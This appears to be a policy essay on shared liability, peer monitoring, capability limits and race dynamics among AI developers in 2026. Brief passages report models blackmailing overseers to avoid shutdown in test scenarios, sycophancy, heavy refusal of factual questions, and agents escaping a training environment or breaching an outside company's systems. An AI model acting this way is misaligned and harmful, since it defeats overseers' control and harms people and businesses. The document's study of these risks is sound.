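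Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls its regulators for its own benefit. Sacks wrote that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customize for themselves. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks also objected to a proposal to regulate models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a leading model takes about a hundred times as many.

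This is a claim about raising rivals' costs, and Amodei's sincerity doesn't settle it, because a rule can come from sincere fear and still hurt small firms more than necessary. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) offers good evidence that the fears are genuine. AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent.

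The threshold is the easiest part of the dispute to resolve. Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A higher threshold would answer much of that complaint, but it would also leave out smaller models that may be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry particularly about models anyone can download and modify. In *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, Kahn (2026) adds that licensing doesn't have to lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

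*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column by Erick Erickson that Anthropic's model Claude mostly wrote, identifies Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the year before, so it could easily afford audits. If the column is right, the threat to Meta must come from limits on what it may release, and the dispute is partly between a leading developer and a rich competitor that is behind.

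The parts of Amodei's plan would affect competitors differently. Audits with fixed costs favor big companies. An equal waiting period would tend to keep companies in their current order, which suits the leader. But if the government blocked only the most advanced models, the leader would have to stop while others caught up, and a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for that. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore plausible for audits and weaker for the power to block models, but it depends on details that the outline doesn't specify.

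Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially when the company proposing the rules is winning the race. Stronger public regulation would answer his objection, but not Sacks's.

Neither Sacks nor Amodei wants to weaken product liability, though Amodei considers it insufficient without regulation. The EU is strengthening it, and from December 9, 2026 will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. But Amodei's November essay says that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Friedman's scheme would depart from that principle by charging Anthropic for disasters that were entirely another company's fault. A leading company can support common safety standards and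 still resist shared liability, which would give its rivals a financial reason to check whether it meets them.

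## Would a dominant AI developer carry the monitoring burden?

If the law made AI developers share liability, the firm that owed the most might not be the one with the best models. Google is the largest developer by total revenue, but Anthropic is probably the largest by revenue from AI models. A ranking by computing power depends on whether chips count toward the company that owns them or the one that uses them. Lawmakers would have to choose among these measures, and their choice would largely determine which company has the most reason to monitor the others.

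### How unequal are the developers?

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Net assets or valuation | Yearly spending on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $403bn (2025) | $415bn net assets | $175–185bn (2026 plan) |
| Microsoft | $282bn (year to June 2025) | $344bn net assets | $150bn (late 2025 rate) |
| Meta | $201bn (2025) | $217bn net assets | $115–135bn (2026 plan) |
| Anthropic | $65bn (July 2026 rate) | $1.75tn market value | $40bn (autumn 2026 rate) |
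| OpenAI | $40bn (August 2026 rate) | $852bn valuation (March 2026) | $60bn (rough estimate for 2026) |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | $16bn (SpaceX, 2025) | $1.77tn (SpaceX, June 2026) | $20bn (assumed) |
| Mistral | $0.4bn (early 2026 rate) | $14bn valuation (2025) | 18,000 chips planned in 2025 |
| Alibaba | $137bn (year to March 2025) | $150bn net assets | $18bn (average of a three-year plan) |
| ByteDance | $155bn (2024) | $330bn valuation (2025) | $23bn (2026 plan) |

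For the big public companies, the last column shows capital spending, which pays for buildings and other equipment as well as AI chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two well-known Chinese developers, are private and much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance.

The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). They are run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, so they can be far above what a fast-growing company has actually earned. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to its prospectus, as described in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That was about 13.5 times its revenue in the same months of 2025.

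Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, which also reports that OpenAI's spending triples each year. The table's figure for OpenAI assumes that it spent about $7 billion in 2024 and has tripled its spending each year since.

Anthropic went public in November. Its shares opened at $111.50, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. xAI has no share price of its own because it reached the stock market by merging with SpaceX (钛媒体, *四位掌权者，四种命运*).

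### Who could pay $20 billion now?

When Trout asked in 2025 which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, the technology giants clearly could, but the startups were doubtful. That has changed for the leading startups. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus in October (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It then raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). A $20 billion liability would take less than a tenth of Anthropic's combined funds.

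OpenAI could probably pay too. It raised $122 billion in the round that set its March valuation, although investors promised some of that money in later installments. It can't yet raise money on the stock market, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected it to go public in 2027. Mistral would still fail the test, since the bill would be larger than its 2025 valuation.

Trout predicted that the startups would be either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, and so far that looks right. But cash on hand overstates what victims could collect. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about 20 years of spending at its recent rate. If customers left after a catastrophe, Anthropic would lose revenue while still owing its suppliers, unless its contracts let it cancel. Its market value is even less useful for paying victims, because the share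 price would probably collapse when the damages came due.

The problem would return if the loss were larger. If Anthropic bore 40 percent of the liability, it could pay its $40 billion share of a $100 billion residual loss, but not its $400 billion share of a $1 trillion loss.

Trout also doubts that ability to pay makes much difference to how careful these companies are. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave no differently if the law required their companies to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. That is a guess about two people, but it fits the earlier point that a threatened loss can't restrain managers who think the accident won't happen.

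### Whose share would be largest?

Suppose the group consists of the seven Western developers in the table, and Mistral causes a disaster that leaves $100 billion unpaid. The other six must cover it. The next table applies the contribution rule with the same invented monitoring figures as before. Under those figures, the group does best by spending $184 million a year on monitoring, which reduces the yearly probability of the accident from 2 percent to 0.05 percent.

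| Basis for shares | Largest share | Next largest | What the largest would spend | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | Google, 40% | Microsoft, 28% | $139m | 0.13% |
| Total revenue, with Amazon as a member | Amazon, 42% | Google, 23% | $141m | 0.12% |
| Revenue from AI models | Anthropic, 43% | OpenAI, 27% | $143m | 0.12% |
| Computing power owned | Google, 38% | Microsoft, 32% | $136m | 0.13% |
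| Computing power used for AI models | Google, 26% | Microsoft, 22% | $117m | 0.19% |
| Equal shares | 17% each | 17% each | $95m in total | 0.30% |

Two rows need assumptions. The AI revenue row assumes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI together earn $45 billion a year from AI models. The row for computing power used assumes that Google, Microsoft and Meta devote half their capital spending to their own models.

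Among the formulas other than equal shares, the choice affects who monitors much more than how much monitoring takes place. Depending on the formula, the largest member could be Google, Amazon or Anthropic, but it would spend between $117 million and $143 million on monitoring in every case.

None of these formulas produces a member as dominant as firm A in the earlier example, which owed half of the loss and two and a half times as much as the next firm. A member that could commit to not monitoring would still choose to monitor only if its share were about four times the next largest, and the widest gap in the table is less than two to one. Under the total revenue formula, Google would bear about $189 million a year in monitoring costs and expected payments if it did the monitoring. If it could convince Microsoft that it never would, Microsoft would spend $121 million and Google's cost would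 fall to about $71 million. Microsoft has the same incentive to convince Google that it would never monitor.

But companies with similar shares have more reason to negotiate. If shares followed total revenue, the six companies would gain about $29 million a year by agreeing on the best level of monitoring instead of leaving it to Google. If shares followed computing power used, they would gain about $76 million. The nuclear operators, whose largest member had 22 percent of the liability, agreed on a joint budget, and AI developers might do the same.

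### Why the ranking is unstable

AI developers' rankings can change within a year, whereas nuclear operators' shares change slowly because reactors take years to build and run for decades. You and Bye's figures imply that Anthropic had 30 percent of the two leading startups' combined revenue at the end of 2025 and 62 percent by August 2026. Under a formula based on the previous year's revenue, OpenAI's share would have been more than twice Anthropic's just as Anthropic was overtaking it. By the time the company with the most reason to build an inspection team had the team ready, another company might have more reason to pay for it.

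Which developer would owe the most also depends on how revenue is counted. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. If a formula credited those companies with half of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic's share of AI revenue would fall from 43 to 22 percent and OpenAI would owe the most.

Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its chips, with no clause letting it take them back, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Taiwanese report on an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. If ownership of computing power determined liability, Google would owe more because of chips that Anthropic was using to train a competing model. That might be defensible, because a supplier has some power over its customer, but Google had given up the most obvious form of that power,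 the right to take the chips back.

The same analysis ranked Google only fifth among AI developers in July 2026, partly because it had rented out so much computing power. The order has changed quickly and may change again, but the richest member of a liability group can be behind other members in AI development. Google might then owe the largest share for accidents at companies whose newest models were more capable than any its own inspectors had seen at Google.

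Deployment is another possible measure. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI systems in use, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so the largest must have at least 27 percent. Deployment reflects one kind of danger better than revenue does, because a fault in a widely used model can cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. But a disaster could also start with an unreleased model, which has no deployments to count.

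### Chinese and open-weight developers

Adding Alibaba and ByteDance to the group would reduce Google's share of total revenue from 40 to 31 percent. Google would then spend $126 million a year on monitoring instead of $139 million. This assumes that an American law could make the Chinese companies pay. If it could not, and the other members had to cover their shares, Google would be back at 40 percent.

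If the group left out Chinese developers, it would owe nothing for an accident at ByteDance, so its members would have no liability reason to spend anything on preventing one. They might still want to prevent one to protect their reputations or the public, but the scheme would not help them do so. Admitting Chinese developers would not be enough to solve this, because Chinese and American authorities could both object to rivals inspecting their companies' most advanced models.

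The problem is hardest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer can't recall copies after release, so other members would have to find any danger beforehand. The developer may also earn little from the people who use its model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Moonshot's Kimi K3 competitive, according to 台灣產經新聞網. If liability shares were based on revenue, a company like Moonshot would owe almost nothing for other firms' accidents and have almost no reason to monitor them, even if its own model could do as much harm as theirs.

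A formula based on the computing power used in training would give open-weight developers larger shares, though still small ones if they train with little computing power. It would do little about their inability to pay. The larger members would have to watch these developers far more closely than the developers watched them, for the same reasons that apply to any small firm.

### What developers already pay for together

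No liability pool exists yet, but developers already do some safety work that benefits their competitors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes technical guidance and helps its members share information, but it does not inspect them as INPO inspects nuclear plants.

In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into a developer's systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This covers much of what a liability group would want to know. But a developer that discovers a dangerous capability still decides whether to report it, and the forum has no equivalent of INPO's evaluation teams, who look for problems that a company has not admitted.

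The forum's founders also announced an AI Safety Fund in 2023, with more than $10 million for independent researchers. The four companies funded it with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. Philanthropists who would owe nothing in a liability pool helped pay for research the companies needed. At August 2026 rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $10 million about every 50 minutes. Each company spends far more on testing its own models, but that spending mainly reduces its own risk.

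Trout expects AI developers to do too little safety research, partly because rivals can free-ride on the results, but developers still do some research jointly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defenses against misuse of language models and defeated most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Each company learned which defenses not to rely on, and this kind of private benefit can make a small contribution worthwhile.

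xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba do not belong to the forum. xAI did sign the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, so staying out of the forum does not mean refusing all cooperation. Still, the forum brings together companies that could mostly pay for their own accidents and leaves out several that could not. A liability group would need to reverse this priority, because its members owe money only when a developer can't pay.

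### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The closest thing to peer monitoring took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Each company turned off some of its external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results in August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to agree with users too readily. In artificial scenarios that gave a model a strong motive and an easy opportunity, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the people in charge of them to avoid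 being shut down.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but they were easier to trick into breaking their rules than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more often but made more mistakes.

The exercise shows that fierce competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results, even about the company that ran the tests. Both companies contributed staff and access, so neither did all the work, and each learned whether its own tests worked on unfamiliar models.

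But the tests covered models that were already on sale, so they came too late to prevent a bad release. Each company also needed the other's permission to test. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. A liability group could not rely on monitoring that either side could end during a commercial dispute.

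By late 2026, outsiders with deeper access were doing more of the monitoring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

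An arrangement like this keeps rival inspectors from learning Anthropic's methods. In a liability group, however, the other members would pay for Anthropic's accidents based on conclusions they could not check. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a rival might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. The members would at least need to trust the evaluator, and preferably help choose it.

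Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organizations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also began publishing figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. If every developer published how it divides its computing power, a liability formula could use the amount actually devoted to AI models instead of the guess in the table above.

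### A proposal to limit capabilities

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's models predict text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wanted to base industry-wide limits on this measure, called perplexity. Developers would commit not to go beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

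A language model gives a probability to each word or fragment that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that followed, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would forbid models whose perplexity was too low.

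On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. OpenAI supported perplexity as a common measure. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

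Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The company published its own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but criticized loss as the basis for a limit. Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results and teaches it much of what makes it useful.

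*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two other problems that Anthropic raised. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Lorica also gives an example of what a limit on pretraining loss alone would miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

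Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think a simple perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing progress. As an example of how a company could game the limit, they suggest that it could surely train an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be within the limit.

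Pachocki had recognized several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies. Comparison is difficult partly because models divide text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 500, but one divides it into 200 fragments and the other into 250. Their average losses are 2.5 and 2, which give perplexities of about 12 and 7. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. Companies would also have to use the same test passages, and somebody would have to check that no model had seen them in training.

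### Who would pay for a slowdown?

Publishing these figures is a small contribution to a shared good. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan wrote that Anthropic was responding in kind, which it did within two weeks. This looks more like the repeated games in which players contribute because others do, than like Olson's largest member providing the good for everyone.

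Complying with a limit is a much larger contribution than paying for inspections. Suppose a three-month delay cost Anthropic 5 percent of its $65 billion yearly revenue, or about $3.3 billion. If Anthropic bore 43 percent of a $100 billion residual loss, and the yearly chance of an accident were 2 percent, its expected liability would be about $860 million a year. Even a delay that removed all of the risk would cost Anthropic more than it saved in liability payments. Shared liability on this scale could therefore lead one company to pay for inspections, but not for a slowdown.

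A limit also resembles Varian's weakest-link case, because a rich company can't comply with it on behalf of a competitor that ignores it. If five developers stop and a sixth continues, the danger from the sixth remains and the other five fall behind. This helps explain why companies publish figures and admit evaluators without waiting for others but want agreement before they slow down. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will accept evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest of its plan for slowing progress only if the whole industry does.

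OpenAI is a partial exception. One of its AI agents escaped from its closed training environment, and OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost". A company has good reason to stop and investigate its own accident, so the pause is better evidence that developers will protect themselves than that they will make sacrifices to protect the group.

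### A few companies share a small cost

So far, the pattern is closer to a few companies sharing a small burden than to one company carrying it for the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic do the most visible work. They tested each other's models, published internal measurements and made the main proposals for limits. An employee of each also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which suggests that frontier developers may need a mutual insurer of their own. No one from Google, Microsoft or Meta, which are much larger by total revenue, co-wrote the report, although it notes that its authors do not speak for their employers.

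This fits Olson's theory if the stake that matters is a company's AI business, but not if the theory expects the richest member to carry the burden. A public backlash or strict new law would threaten almost all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, but only part of Google's. The evidence is suggestive at best, since Google may do a lot of safety work that attracts less attention, and OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial reasons to appear responsible.

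Shared monitoring also looks too limited for the danger the companies themselves describe. More than three years after its founding, the forum has no inspectors of its own, while the nuclear operators had a body to evaluate one another's plants within a year of Three Mile Island. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a wider slowdown. Courts would probably not make developers pay for most of that lost output, so even a liability group would give them too little reason to prevent it.

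Shared liability could change both who monitors and how much they do. Under a formula based on AI revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI would together owe about 70 percent of a smaller firm's residual loss, so the companies that already monitor the most would have the most reason to do more. If shares were based on total revenue instead, those two would together owe about 10 percent, and Google and Microsoft would have far more reason to monitor than they have now.

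## Do leading and trailing AI developers accept different risks?

Anthropic and OpenAI do the most visible monitoring, but they would be less useful monitors if they were also the most willing to compromise on safety. A leader may be careful because it has a lot to lose, or careless because a rival is close behind. Formal models of AI races give different results on which is more likely, partly because they are based on different assumptions about who can cause a disaster.

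### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

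A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Lowering s gives a team a better chance of winning but makes a win more likely to end in disaster. Each team balances the two, given what it expects the others to do.

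The result depends on what the n teams know about one another. In each case below, a team chooses complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the fewest precautions.
- If everybody knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

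In the last case, the second team could win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader cuts its safety just far enough that the second team wouldn't find going that low worth the danger. With e = 1, a leader 0.9 ahead accepts a 10 percent chance of disaster, and one 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 percent chance.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2. The figures are useful for comparing situations, not as forecasts.

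| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams increases the chance of disaster, and in most situations so does adding more teams. Adding teams does not increase it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than skipping precautions, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

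In this model, the race usually becomes more dangerous when developers know how close their rivals are. This is a problem for a liability group, because inspections and published measurements can reveal that information. The danger comes from learning that a rival is close, however, and a leader that learns it is far ahead can choose complete safety without losing the race. Monitoring can also show whether a rival is being careful. The model leaves out this effect because, in the model, each team already works out the others' safety levels for itself.

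### When the developer behind can cause the disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a reckless trailing developer matters only because it puts pressure on the leader. A liability group, however, would have to pay for a disaster even if the developer that caused it was behind.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. A laggard waits until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if it isn't capable enough to have much chance of winning. But if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, it deploys the technology before learning how to make it safe. In that case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up.

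A simplified example shows why. Suppose a laggard would lose 100 in a disaster, and its rival has a 90 percent chance of winning if the laggard waits. If the laggard deploys now, it has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and some chance of winning at once. If neither happens, it is in the same position as if it had waited.

| Chance of winning by deploying now | Loss if the rival wins | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from deploying now | Choice |
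|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 18 | 27 | Wait |
| 40% | 80 | 72 | 49 | Deploy |
| 5% | 80 | 72 | 74 | Wait |

The developer furthest behind is desperate, but taking a risk would hardly improve its chances. This fits the evidence from weightlifters and biathletes, where those close enough to catch up were the most tempted to take risks.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a risky technology safer can partly or completely backfire, because it encourages competitors to deploy technology they would otherwise have held back. Suppose better safety tools halve the chance of disaster in the last row, from 20 to 10 percent. The expected loss from deploying now is then 71, slightly less than from waiting, so the laggard deploys and the immediate danger from it rises from zero to 10 percent. Friedman expects members of a liability group to share alignment tools. This would usually help,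 but the group would also need to watch for developers that respond by taking on riskier projects.

### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round.

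The results supported neither of the experiment's planned predictions. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60 percent. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 to 90 percent higher if an opponent had just chosen it, other things being equal. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

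The evidence about position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one full statistical model and a fifth in the other. The first estimate was barely statistically significant, and the second was not. A lead did not have this effect among players who had just chosen Unsafe. Winners also chose Unsafe more often overall than losers, which is expected because Unsafe choices move a player forward faster.

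Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was low, always choosing Unsafe did best. When it was medium, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then respond to the opponent. When it was highest, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then respond. These results assume that players strongly favor the most successful strategies, but the model matched the experiment most closely when players behaved much more randomly.

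The players endangered only themselves, whereas an AI developer can harm people who never agreed to take part. But if developers, like the players, respond more to one another than to their own rank, peer monitoring could help even without punishments, by reassuring a company that its competitors are being careful.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), where AGI means AI with broadly human-level abilities, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing overestimate its gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Supporters often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to race whatever the other does. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, a developer can have a selfish reason to hold back.

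### Who cuts safety?

| Source | Who takes the fewest precautions |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, if nobody knows anyone's capability | All teams equally |
| Armstrong and colleagues, if teams know only their own capability | Teams that know they are weak |
| Armstrong and colleagues, if everyone's capability is known | The winning team has fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is |
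| Stafford and colleagues | A capable laggard may cut corners if the rivals are very hostile |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Players whose opponent has just taken a risk, and possibly players who are behind |

AI developers can test one another's released systems but know much less about those still in development, so their situation falls between Armstrong and colleagues' second and third cases. Their systems can also cause harm before anyone wins the race. A capable laggard may therefore be dangerous, as Stafford and colleagues predict, but it can also push the leader into taking more risks. None of these theoretical models gives a reason to expect that leaders will be careful whatever their rivals do.

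Carelessness may also be a cause of a firm's lead rather than a result of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers prepared to abandon safety might reach superintelligence first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, carelessness can't put a team ahead when teams know at least their own capability, because the most capable team always wins. The experiment allowed this effect, and the winners did choose Unsafe more often.

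The same paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The most reckless developer may therefore be little known, and a liability group limited to well-known companies would exclude it.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers publish policies that set out when they will hold back a dangerous model. Several of these policies make caution depend on what competitors do.

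Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic's old policy specified the safety measures it would need at each capability level and committed the company to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic makes three promises that depend on competitors.

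| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
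| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding threshold, meaning roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI's contribution to research has probably helped to double the pace of progress. The promise to delay while in the lead applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

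These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That includes the case in which the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model is most dangerous. Anthropic writes only that it would strongly consider pausing in situations its promises don't cover.

Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The concern is sensible, but by this reasoning a single reckless developer could release Anthropic from its promise to delay.

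Peer monitoring could help close this gap. Anthropic has to match its competitors' protection only if it has strong evidence that all of them are safe, and it may not be able to get that evidence on its own. Inspectors with access to every developer could provide it. Monitoring is therefore useful even when it finds nothing wrong, because it can bring a careful company's promise into force.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a different kind of exception, which lets the company reduce its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a shorter version, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune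 (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

The last condition sets a low minimum. If a competitor's safeguards stopped half of all attempts to misuse its model and OpenAI's stopped 90 percent, that condition alone would let OpenAI fall to 51 percent. The requirement not to increase overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it. Its safety advisers also consider the danger from other companies' models when deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, so a careless competitor can affect the decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the exception.

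In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly warned that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them. In a framework published the same month, Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a danger that a competitor's model had already created might not count.

Companies with very different positions in the race have these clauses in their policies, so trailing developers aren't the only ones willing to relax safety because of competitors. But a clause that permits a company to weaken its safeguards doesn't show that it has done so. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February change, raises the broader worry that other developers may see no reason to make an unconditional commitment if Anthropic can't.

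### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI acted more cautiously in August 2026 than the exception in its policy might suggest. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, another model in development, had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

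OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls, while a significant number of other tasks stayed on hold. On September 1, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had critical abilities, the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

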